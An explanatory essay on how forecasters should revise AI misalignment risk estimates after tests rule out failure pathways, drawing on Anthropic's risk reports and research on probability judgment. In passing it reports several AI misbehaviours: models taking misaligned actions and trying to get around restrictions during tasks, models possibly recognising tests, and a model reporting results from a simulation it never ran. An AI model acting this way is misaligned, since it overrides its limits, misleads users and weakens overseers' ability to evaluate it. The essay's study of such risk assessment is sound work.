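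All eight would belong to pathway A in the running example. In a report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic explicitly excludes harm in which people's own bad intentions play a central role. Its August report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a forum post about that report, notes that this list isn't exhaustive either. A "low" rating for misalignment therefore covers much less than the forecaster's 20%, which includes every kind of serious failure.

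Several small risks can also add up to a larger one. If eight non-overlapping pathways each had a 0.5% probability, the total would be 4%. Someone could reasonably call the risk from each pathway "very low" and the total risk "low".

Some evidence applies to several pathways at once. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) was strongly reassured about pathways that require a model to carry out a long plan reliably and without detection, and less reassured about others. Lacking a skill makes a model less likely to fail through any pathway that requires it. If the next model has the skill, the probabilities of all those pathways can rise together.

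Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) still assesses individual pathways but puts eight general claims first. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. Three concern how likely serious misalignment is and how much harm to expect from it, and two concern how much safeguards would limit that harm. The other two are that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low and that Anthropic's analysis of possible threats is sufficient. If that analysis has missed an important pathway, support for the other seven claims may not help much.

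Anthropic also claims that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour generally and that the company doesn't know about. It cites four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarial training, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. It rates such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each line of evidence alone, and "very unlikely" based on all four together.

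As with repeated tests for pathway A, the stronger conclusion follows only if the four lines of evidence don't all share a blind spot. Anthropic lists one possible shared blind spot, which is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

Anthropic reuses earlier risk assessments instead of rebuilding the whole argument for each new model. It rated Opus 5 mainly by comparing it with Claude Fable 5, whose risk it had already rated "very low". Opus 5 was no more capable overall and appeared no more worrying in its behaviour, and Anthropic found nothing about its covert abilities that made the assessment less trustworthy. The Fable 5 assessment built on Anthropic's April *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview. These comparisons save work, but any mistake in the April assessment could carry over to the later ones.

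### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic's risk rating rose gradually for months before the label changed. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic initially rated the risk "very low but not negligible". By June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 described the risk as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

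| Date | What Anthropic assessed | Risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| June 2026 | Sonnet 5 | Very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview |
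| August 2026 | Its models in general | Low |
| September 2026 | Opus 5.5 | Low |

Until August, Anthropic did not treat the bad behaviour it found in its models as a large risk. In its assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. But it didn't believe the model had dangerous goals of its own, so it saw no significant rise in the risk. It reasoned the same way about Opus 5, which occasionally tried to get around restrictions while working on a user's task.

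In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it changed the rating to "low" because it was less certain after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A company can become less certain without finding that its latest model is worse. In the running example, a forecaster who moved to 14.5% after a clean test would go back up to 16.7% if they decided that the test would have caught A only half the time.

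This helps explain why Opus 5.5 has a higher risk rating than Opus 5 had two months earlier, even though it did better on alignment tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that in one evaluation Opus 5.5 tried to cross its assigned limits about 85% less often than Opus 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the company has widened its alignment testing to include longer tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, but that the testing "still has limits".

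The August report also disclosed a failure in Anthropic's safeguards against help with biological weapons. They had been off for 11 months on platforms where contractors give feedback on models, according to a Russian news article, *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). About 50,000 contractors had held 133 million conversations there. Anthropic searched the conversations and found no clear malicious use, but concluded that other problems it didn't know about were now more likely. Its February report hadn't treated the platforms as a source of risk.

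A forecaster who discovers a new pathway would normally subtract its probability from the entry for unlisted pathways. But the discovery can also be evidence that the list was less complete than it seemed. Suppose the forecaster in the running example gives a new pathway 1%, then raises the unlisted entry from 3% to 4% because the search had missed something important. The overall estimate rises from 20% to about 22%.

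People can read the same disclosures and revise in opposite directions without being inconsistent, because how news should change someone's estimate depends on what they expected. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi called the August report a "moderately positive update overall", provided that Anthropic wasn't silently leaving out the worst. He had expected mistakes at least as bad as the ones it described. Anthropic apparently hadn't, so it had reason to become more worried.

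Omissions from the report also matter. Anthropic had Mythos 5 review it, and *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* says the model called the report mostly candid but criticised it for leaving out the most informative incident. Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair.

Outside reviewers could check only part of Anthropic's risk assessments. METR (2026) had some non-public evidence when it reviewed the report on Opus 4.6. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three METR reviewers, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Such a review can find gaps in an argument,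 but it can't independently establish that the underlying tests were sound.

### What the words hide

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The summary had called the alignment risk "low", while the detailed section called it "very low". The correction fixed a drafting error, but the August change between the same two ratings was a real revision, and a reader who saw only the ratings couldn't have told them apart.

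A word can also hide large changes and exaggerate small ones. Suppose "very low" means less than 1% and "low" means 1% to 5%. These figures are invented, but any set of categories has the same problem:

| Estimate before | Estimate after | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | 0.90% | Very low | Very low |
| 0.90% | 0.54% | Very low | Very low |
| 0.90% | 1.10% | Very low | Low |

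In the second row, the forecaster has ruled out a pathway that made up 40% of the risk. The revision is correct and large in relative terms, but the rating doesn't change. An unchanged rating is therefore weak evidence that a developer has revised too little.

Risk ratings expressed in words are also hard to combine. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 2% and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" to mean a 60% chance that safeguards prevent the harm, which gives a risk of 2% × 40%, or 0.8%. Another reader takes the same phrases to mean 10% and 55%, which gives 10% × 45%, or 4.5%. The second estimate is more than five times the first, even though both readers accept the same argument. Developers can avoid this by stating the range of probabilities each phrase covers.

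Developers can also change the definitions behind their ratings. Anthropic revised its thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons between its February and August reports. The weapons threshold had covered models that significantly help attackers, and now covers only models that can functionally replace scarce experts. A model could cross the old threshold but not the new one, so "not reached" may mean different things in different reports.

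### "Ruled out" and "cannot rule out"

Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities because it can't rule them out, which isn't quite the same as finding that the model has them. The company says it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes the threshold. Opus 5 is more capable than models that Anthropic already treated this way, so the company applies the same kind of protections to it.

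Failing to rule out a pathway isn't by itself evidence for it. "We can't rule out pathway A" is true whether A has a probability of 1% or 90%. If a team's test for A breaks down for an unrelated reason and gives no result, the forecaster in the running example should stay at 20%, not read the team's "cannot rule out" as a warning and move to 30%.

Any model with a given dangerous capability will pass a rule-out task for it, so a model that fails can be ruled out. A pass does not allow this, but it can still be evidence that the model has the capability. Suppose a forecaster gives a model a 10% chance of having the capability. If 30% of models without it would also pass, a pass raises the probability to 27%. If every model would pass, the probability stays at 10%. As AI models improve, more of them pass without having the dangerous capability, so a pass becomes less informative.

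In an outside review, METR found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported a "very low" rating for the risk from automated research. That is a reason to rely less on the rating, but it doesn't show that the risk is high.

Precautions can make sense even when a developer thinks a dangerous capability is unlikely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has the capability, and that releasing it without safeguards would cause an expected 50 units of harm if it does. The expected harm is then 5 units, so safeguards that prevent it are worth having if their drawbacks amount to only 1 unit.

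Once safeguards are in place, a company has less reason to settle whether a model has crossed the threshold that requires them. Anthropic says it may discuss this in less detail if it has already taken the necessary measures. This is reasonable for someone deciding how to release a model, but forecasters learn less about the model's capability, and they shouldn't treat the decision to add safeguards as a new test result.

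### Safety cases and the counting of doubts

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Regulators have long required safety cases in industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil. The writer breaks a broad claim, such as "this model is safe enough to release", into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. Anthropic's eight claims about misalignment have much the same structure.

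Recording which tests support each claim makes it easier to revise a conclusion later. If someone discredits a test, the developer can find every claim that relied on it. The record doesn't provide probabilities, though, so a forecaster still needs to know how much risk each claim covers and whether the claims depend on the same evidence.

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed a method called eliminative argumentation for judging how much confidence such an argument deserves. The writer lists reasons to doubt the argument, then looks for evidence that removes them. Someone might doubt that a claim is true, that the evidence for it is sound, or that the claim follows from the evidence. The method records how many doubts the writer has removed, so 9|10 means nine out of ten.

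That count isn't the share of the risk removed. Suppose the doubts are ten separate failure pathways that together make up the forecaster's 20%:

| How the 20% is divided | Pathways excluded | Overall estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2% for each of the ten | Any nine | 2.4% |
| 1% for each of nine, 11% for the tenth | The nine small ones | 12.1% |
| 1% for each of nine, 11% for the tenth | Only the large one | 10.1% |

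The first two rows both score 9|10, but the exclusions remove about 88% of the original risk in the first and only about 40% in the second. In the third row, excluding one large pathway removes more risk than excluding nine small ones. A team could improve its score without making anything safer by splitting each of the nine small pathways into two, which would turn 9|10 into 18|19.

A forecaster who has ruled out most failure pathways may still doubt the tests used to rule them out. Suppose ten pathways have a probability of 2% each, and tests have come back clean for nine of them. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance the tests were worthless and would have come back clean regardless. If the tests were worthless, 20 of every 100 possible futures still end in failure. If they were perfect, the clean results eliminate 18 of those futures, leaving 2 failures among 82. Weighting the two cases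 by 30% and 70% gives 7.4 failures out of 87.4 futures, or 8.5%. That is more than three times the 2.4% that the forecaster would reach by trusting the tests completely.

The count is still useful when nobody can give sensible probabilities, because it shows which doubts are left and gives reviewers a list to add to. It becomes misleading when someone reads 9 out of 10 as 90% safe.

### A release limit

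Suppose a developer will release a model only if the overall risk estimate is 15% or lower. This limit is invented for the running example and is far higher than most people would accept for a serious failure. The forecaster starts at 20%, so the developer can't release the model without further evidence.

| Evidence about pathway A | Overall estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 20.0% | Wait |
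| Clean result from a test that detects A half the time | 16.7% | Wait |
| Clean result from a test that detects A 80% of the time | 14.5% | Release |
| Clean result from a perfect test | 13.0% | Release |

A single test has to detect A about 74% of the time for a clean result to lower the estimate to 15%. If the team reports only that its test was "clean", the developer doesn't have enough information to decide.

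A forecaster who stays at 20% after a perfect test would stop a release that meets the limit, and one who treats the weaker test as a complete exclusion would move to 13.0% and approve a release that doesn't. If a failure would cause a loss of 100 units, releasing the model brings a benefit of 15, and not releasing it loses nothing, the developer should release the model when the risk is below 15%. Wrongly waiting when the risk is 13.0% gives up an expected 2 units, while wrongly releasing when it is 16.7% loses an expected 1.7.

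With these figures, the two mistakes are about equally harmful. That changes if waiting does little harm while the developer runs a better test, because the developer can end a delay but may be unable to undo a serious failure. An error that doesn't change the decision does no harm here, although it could matter in a later decision that uses the same estimate.

If a developer lowers its overall risk estimate too little after a test rules out one pathway, it has little reason to pay for such tests and may keep spending money on that pathway. If it lowers the estimate too much, it may relax its precautions against misuse or accidents, which the test didn't cover.

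When a risk estimate is close to the limit, a small error can reverse the release decision. If the developer adds a second, independent test that also detects A half the time, two clean results bring the estimate to 14.9%, which is just low enough for a release. But if the unlisted pathways should have had 4% instead of 3%, the same results give 16.0%, which is too high. Nobody can test the entry for unlisted pathways, and Help Net Security reports that Anthropic acknowledges current evaluations can't identify every potential failure before a model's release.

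## Methods for making revisions the right size

A forecaster who rules out pathway A but keeps a risk estimate of 20% may be holding a category's total fixed, forgetting to redo a sum, or responding sensibly to something else in the evidence. Each case needs a different remedy. Researchers have tested several methods for improving probability judgments, but mostly on students, intelligence analysts and AI models, not on people who forecast AI risk. These methods correct different errors, and a popular one that works by elimination showed no benefit when tested.

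### Writing down the revision before the test

Before a test for A, the forecaster can write down the risk estimate they expect to have if the result is clean. This is a conditional forecast, like the forecasts about warning signs in *Conditional Trees*. It guards against explaining the result away, for instance by deciding that deception never mattered much. Anyone can compare the written figure with the forecaster's later estimate.

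The method works only if people can foresee how news will change their minds. *Updating* (Zhao, Crupi and colleagues, 2012) tested this in three experiments with Princeton undergraduates. One group learned a fact and then judged the probability of something else. Another group answered the same questions while only supposing the fact. Under Bayes's rule, learning and supposing should lead to the same answer.

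In the first experiment, 40 students used decks of 20 cards. Each card showed a dog or a duck, and a green or yellow square. Students saw every card for about half a second, then drew one face down. In the learning group, the experimenter uncovered half of the card, for example the half with the animal, and the student estimated the probability of a colour. In the supposing group, the whole card stayed hidden, and the student estimated the probability of the colour supposing that the card showed a certain animal.

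The make-up of the deck determined the correct answer. The learners missed it by 9 percentage points on average and the supposers by 16. In a second experiment, with new decks and new students, the errors were 13 and 21 points. These two experiments show that supposing is less accurate than learning. They don't show that supposing moves people too little, because the two groups' average answers were almost the same.

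The third experiment asked 60 students about Bill Clinton's results in the 1992 presidential election. The learning group watched the experimenter look up whether he had won or lost one swing state, then estimated the probability of the same result in another. The supposing group only imagined the first result, and a control group heard nothing about a first state.

| Group | Average estimate | Average penalty |
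|---|---|---|
| Learned the first result | 64% | 0.18 |
| Supposed the first result | 53% | 0.25 |
| Control | 51% | 0.29 |

The penalty, or Brier score, is the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Always answering 50% gives a penalty of 0.25. Among people who learned the first result, the average estimate was 13 points from the control group's. Among those who only supposed it, the average was 2 points away, a difference that could easily be chance. The larger revision was more accurate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the people who supposed the first result couldn't imagine what it would be like to really believe it.

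If AI forecasters have the same difficulty, their conditional forecasts will be too close to their current estimates. A forecaster might write down 19% for a perfect clean test, then move to 19% when the result arrives and think the revision is correct because it matches the earlier forecast. The conditional forecast, which was meant to prevent under-revision, would then have caused it.

The exclusion rule can catch this, because if A has a probability of 8%, a conditional forecast of 19% fits only a current overall estimate of 25.5%. It is therefore safer to calculate the conditional forecast from the table and use intuition as a check. If the two disagree, the forecaster can still correct the table before the result can influence the correction.

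### Letting a formula do the combining

Some people judge each part of a problem reasonably but combine their judgments badly. Edwards, who ran the experiment with bags of poker chips, proposed in the 1960s that people should judge how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis and a computer should apply Bayes's rule. For AI risk, people who study the pathways could supply the probabilities, testers could supply the detection probability, and a formula could combine them into a revised estimate.

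When several of these quantities depend on one another, a Bayesian network can replace the formula. It is a diagram with a node for each uncertain event and arrows from causes to effects. Each node has a table giving the event's probability for every combination of its causes. Once someone enters a finding, a program recalculates the probabilities at all the other nodes.

In the running example, an arrow leads from "A will occur" to "the test is clean". The table for the test gives a clean result a 20% chance if A will occur and a 100% chance if it won't. Entering a clean result brings the overall estimate to 14.5%. If the team then repeats the test, the network needs another node for whether the test works on this kind of model, with arrows to both results. Without that node, the program would treat the second result as independent evidence and lower the estimate too much.

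The answer also depends on which parts people estimate. Zhao, Shah and Osherson (2009), in *On the provenance of judgments of conditional probability*, showed students sets of 20 coloured shapes. Students estimated, for example, what share of the red shapes were squares. At other times they estimated the share of all shapes that were red, the share that were red squares and the share that were red but not square. There are two mathematically equivalent ways to calculate the first figure from the others. The table gives the average results for 45 students in the second experiment.

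| True share | Direct estimate | Red squares ÷ red shapes | Red squares ÷ (red squares + other red shapes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 33% | 65% | 45% |
| 67% | 63% | 100% | 71% |
| 89% | 83% | 115% | 86% |

The direct estimates were good, but the first calculation was badly wrong and went above 100%. Students generally overestimated the probability of the narrow description, "red squares", and often underestimated that of the broad one, "red". The second calculation was much more accurate because its numerator and denominator both contain narrow descriptions, whose errors partly cancel.

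The same thing happened in a third experiment with real forecasts, in which 557 people recruited online judged pairs of future events, such as humans walking on Mars by 2050 if NASA merged with the European Space Agency by 2030. The direct estimates averaged 45%, while the first calculation gave 91% and the second 50%.

The exclusion rule uses the overall estimate, which is based on a broad description, and the estimate for pathway A, which is based on a narrow one. If the forecaster has overestimated A, the rule will lower the total too much. For the earlier forecaster whose pathway estimates added up to 28%, it would give 13.0% instead of 15.2%. The form can prevent this by asking what share of the 20% overall estimate belongs to each pathway and accepting only shares that add up to 100%.

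Recent work on AI models gives some idea of how much depends on the combining step. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented a world of proteins in eight classes. They gave a model the starting probability of each class, how likely each experimental result was for each class, and the results themselves, then asked it how probable each class was.

After six experiments, models that answered without reasoning first gave the right class, on average, at least 30 percentage points less probability than an exact Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. Several newer models came close to the exact answer when they could reason first. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly but reported results from a simulation it had not run. With access to a programming tool, it ran the simulation and matched the Bayesian program.

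A forecaster who asks an AI model to update a table should therefore have it run the calculation as code and save the code. But the protein example supplied correct probabilities for everything, and nobody has those for AI risk. A formula prevents mistakes in combining probabilities, but it doesn't correct a bad guess about the detection probability.

### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence analysts often learn a method of elimination called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. Its purpose is to stop them from settling on a favourite explanation and looking only for evidence that fits it. The analyst:

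1. lists the hypotheses across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side;
2. rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent);
3. removes evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart;
4. adds up only the negative ratings and ranks the hypothesis with the smallest total inconsistency as the most likely.

Because the positive ratings don't count, a hypothesis with four ratings of 2 and one of −2 ranks below a hypothesis with three zeros, a 1 and a −1. The method also ignores starting probabilities. Dhami et al. (2019) point out that it diverges from Bayes's theorem when these are far from equal, as they are in the running example. A clean test for A counts only against deception, so misuse and "no failure" would tie for first place, although "no failure" is 16 times as probable.

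Researchers tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts. They randomly assigned half to learn and use it, while the others worked however they liked. Everyone read about a detained man who belonged to one of four tribes. They were told each tribe's size, how common 12 traits were in each, and which traits the man had. Under Bayes's rule, treating the traits as independent, the probabilities that he belonged to each of the four tribes were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

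| Average result | With the method | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Total probability for the four tribes | 177% | 154% |
| Error per tribe, in percentage points | 26 | 21 |
| Correlation with the correct ranking of tribes | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Correlation of trait ratings with the traits' real usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The differences in the first three rows were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that the method does harm. Analysts who used the method were much better at telling which traits were informative, but their probability estimates showed no sign of being more accurate.

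A grid of tests against pathways could still be useful to a safety team because it shows at a glance which tests bear on which pathways. If each cell contains the probability of the test result under that pathway instead of a rating, and the team records each pathway's starting probability beside the grid, the team has all the numbers it needs to apply Bayes's rule.

### Correcting estimates that don't add up

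Both groups of analysts gave the four tribes probabilities that totaled far more than 100%. A coherence correction adjusts such answers to fit the rules of probability. A program finds the closest set of probabilities that obeys those rules, usually by minimizing the sum of the squared changes. If someone gives four mutually exclusive possibilities 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which total 120%, the program subtracts five percentage points from each.

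This correction reduced the analysts' average error from 23 points to 15. Dividing each answer by the total instead reduced it to 13. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 9.

These gains are weak evidence about the analysts' knowledge. The researchers also applied the correction to randomly generated answers, and the average error fell from 33 points to 21, about the same proportion as for the analysts. The correction removed the excess in the totals, which doesn't require any information about the tribes.

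Taking equal amounts from large and small entries can also rule out a pathway without any evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives 84% to no failure, 12% to misuse, 9% to accidents and 1% to unlisted pathways, a total of 106%. The closest set of probabilities that adds up to 100% gives the unlisted pathways zero. Dividing each entry by the total would leave them at 0.9%.

A more serious limitation appears when the forecaster in the running example revises badly. A perfect test has excluded A, and the forecaster now reports the figures in the first column of this table:

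| | Reported | Nearest coherent set | Required by the earlier probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 5% | 5.9% | 5.4% |
| Accidents | 5% | 5.9% | 4.3% |
| Unlisted pathways | 4% | 4.9% | 3.3% |
| **Overall estimate** | **18%** | **16.6%** | **13.0%** |
| No failure | 84% | 83.4% | 87.0% |

The reported figures contradict each other twice. The pathways add up to 14%, not 18%, and failure and no failure add up to 102%. Let T be the corrected overall estimate in percent. The three pathways have to rise from a total of 14 to T, which costs least if each rises by a third of the difference. No failure has to become 100 − T, which is a change of 16 − T from the reported 84. The program therefore minimises:

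(T − 18)² + (T − 14)²/3 + (T − 16)²

The minimum is at T = 16.6. The new figures are coherent, but the overall estimate is still 3.5 points too high. The program missed the under-revision because it compared the forecaster's current numbers only with one another, not with the earlier ones.

Category-based updating escapes the correction altogether, because its figures already add up and the program would leave them alone.

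Adding the earlier probabilities to the program would expose the conflict, but someone must still decide which numbers to trust. If the original 20% and the 8% for A stay fixed, the new estimate must be 13.0%. If the program may adjust the 20%, the 8% and the new 18% equally freely, the closest consistent figures are 21.8%, 6.5% and 16.3%, respectively. That compromise would suit a forecaster who doubted all three figures, but not one who had thought hard about the first two and guessed the third.

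### Asking with more than one list

Neither a formula nor a coherence correction helps if the list of pathways has distorted the answers. People who divide probability among K possibilities tend to shift their answers towards 1/K for each, the share they would give if they knew nothing about the possibilities. The two studies in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that this still happens when people can give a range instead of a single number.

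*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models the bias as a mixture of a person's own view and an equal split. In simplified form:

judged share = w × own view + (1 − w) × 1/K

The weight w is 1 for someone the list doesn't affect and lower for someone it does. Asking the same question with lists of different lengths will reveal any difference between w and 1.

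For example, suppose a forecaster believes deception accounts for 40% of the risk and gives that belief a weight w of 0.8. The original list has four entries, so an equal split gives each 25%, and the forecaster reports 37% for deception. A second list divides misuse and accidents into finer types, making eight entries of 12.5% each, and the forecaster reports 34.5%. The two answers should have matched, because the second list only divided the other categories. The equal share fell by 12.5 points and the answer by 2.5, so the equal split has a weight of 0.2. Removing its effect from either answer gives the forecaster's original 40%.

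The choice of list makes only a small difference to the revision here. Excluding deception lowers an overall estimate of 20% to 13.6% with the first list and 14.1% with the second, compared with 13.0% on the forecaster's own view. The list would matter more for a forecaster with weaker opinions about the pathways.

The calculation assumes that the forecaster's first answer doesn't influence the second. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) includes a "carryover" bias in its model, in which answers to earlier questions influence later ones. If the forecaster moved the second answer halfway back to the first, to 35.75%, the calculation would recover 38.3% instead of 40%. Giving the lists to different people avoids the carryover, but then real disagreement between them can look like an effect of the lists.

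Every list should have an entry for unlisted pathways, and a team can test whether forecasters give it enough weight. In the running example, accidents account for 20% of the risk and unlisted pathways for 15%. If the team gives some forecasters a list without accidents, their unlisted entry should rise to about 35%. If it rises only to 22%, these forecasters respond to missing pathways much as the students did with the car diagrams, and the team should suspect that the 15% is too low as well. The test can't measure the risk from pathways the team hasn't thought of, but it can show whether the estimate for them is probably too high or too low.

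### Consistency checks for AI forecasters

AI models now make forecasts too, and a program can check them for contradictions by asking hundreds of related questions. This is attractive for questions about catastrophes because it doesn't require waiting for the events to happen. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses ten such checks. One tests whether the current estimate is the right weighted average of the estimates with and without A, so it would catch a model that gives failure a 20% chance both in its current estimate and in its estimate without A. It can detect this error, which the coherence correction missed, because it includes a probability for the case that A is absent.

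Paleka and colleagues measured contradictions between forecasts by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. The forecaster who reported 18% after excluding A offers such a profit. A trader could spend a total of $14 on three tickets, one each for failure through misuse, an accident and an unlisted pathway, and sell a ticket on any failure for $18. Each ticket pays $100 if the failure it covers occurs, so the payouts cancel whatever happens and the trader keeps $4.

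Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used a similar measure on 15 AI models that forecast stock returns. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 to 20 cents per dollar staked, depending on the model. Models with fewer contradictions tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, although accuracy varied much less than guaranteed profit. Irrelevant details in the question could increase the contradictions tenfold.

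Despite that correlation, a consistent forecast can still be bad. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who was certain that every stock would rise by exactly 150% would be perfectly coherent. Likewise, an AI model that gave every failure pathway a probability of zero would pass all the checks and never need to revise.

Attempts to make models more consistent have had mixed results. Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts from 2024 models to remove certain contradictions, but neither accuracy nor results on other checks improved. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, did better by using the reasoning behind each forecast. They had a newer model, GPT-5.1, answer a question and several logically related ones, then trained a smaller model to read all the answers and their reasoning and revise the answers together. The table shows how this and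 other methods changed the original forecasts. A lower Brier score means better accuracy.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in totals that don't add up |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten forecasts for each question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest coherent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without the extra training | +4.0% | −100% |

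The two methods that removed every contradiction were less accurate than the two that left some. When the trained model couldn't see the reasoning, its improvement in accuracy shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. This is consistent with the example of the forecaster's 18%, where arithmetic could show that some number was wrong but not which one. The forecaster's reasons for each number might help identify the wrong one.

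Whether a model can see its earlier answers also affects how consistent its estimates are. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for related probabilities, sometimes in separate conversations and sometimes in one. In separate conversations, the answers usually contradicted each other in more than half of the cases. In a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself in three of the 30 cases and the smaller Gemma 4 in one. A person or program that asks a model for its estimate before and after a pathway is ruled out should therefore show it the earlier table when asking again. Otherwise, any change in the estimate may be unrelated to the evidence.

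All these checks look for contradictions between answers to questions about the same moment or a hypothetical event, so checking actual revisions needs a different measure. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) uses the martingale property, which requires that a forecaster's expected future estimate equal the current one. A forecaster who plans to stay at 20% after excluding A violates this property. Earlier experiments found that language models violate it even on simple statistical tasks.

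*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) defines a more direct measure. It uses a model's own judgments of how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis to calculate how far the model's odds should move, then correlates this with how far they do move. A high correlation shows that a model revises more when the evidence is stronger, but not that its revisions are large enough. A model that always moved exactly half as far as it should would still get a perfect score. To detect under-revision, researchers would also have to compare the sizes of the actual and required changes.

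Training may eventually reduce the need for these repairs. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites several studies in which training made models' probabilities more coherent. In one, researchers used examples to teach models how to update, and the improvement carried over to new tasks.

### A procedure for the running example

A forecaster can combine most of these methods in a few steps. None of the studies tested them together, so the support for combining them comes from the arithmetic and from the evidence for each method separately.

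1. Write down the overall estimate of 20% and each pathway's share of it, including a share for unlisted pathways. Repeat the exercise with a differently divided list, preferably with other people, and look into any large difference before going on.

2. Before the test for A, ask the testers for its detection probability and for a promise to publish the result either way. With a detection probability of 80% and no false alarms, the conditional forecasts are 14.5% for a clean result and 100% if the test finds A. Check them against the current estimate. A clean result has a probability of 93.6%, and 93.6% × 14.5% + 6.4% × 100% gives 20%, as it should.

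3. When the result arrives, write down anything that changes the assumptions. If the model recognised the test and the detection probability was really 50%, the estimate for a clean result becomes 16.7%.

4. Recalculate every line of the table from the earlier probabilities. If the test went as planned and came back clean, A is now 1.7%, misuse 5.3%, accidents 4.3% and unlisted pathways 3.2%. These add up to 14.5%, and no failure has 85.5%.

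5. To report any other figure, write down a reason that somebody else could check. A forecaster who prefers 18% might say that the finding also points towards misuse. To reach 18% that way, the finding would have to be about 1.8 times as likely in a future with misuse as in one with no failure. A forecaster who can't defend that number, or name another change of the same strength, should report 14.5%.
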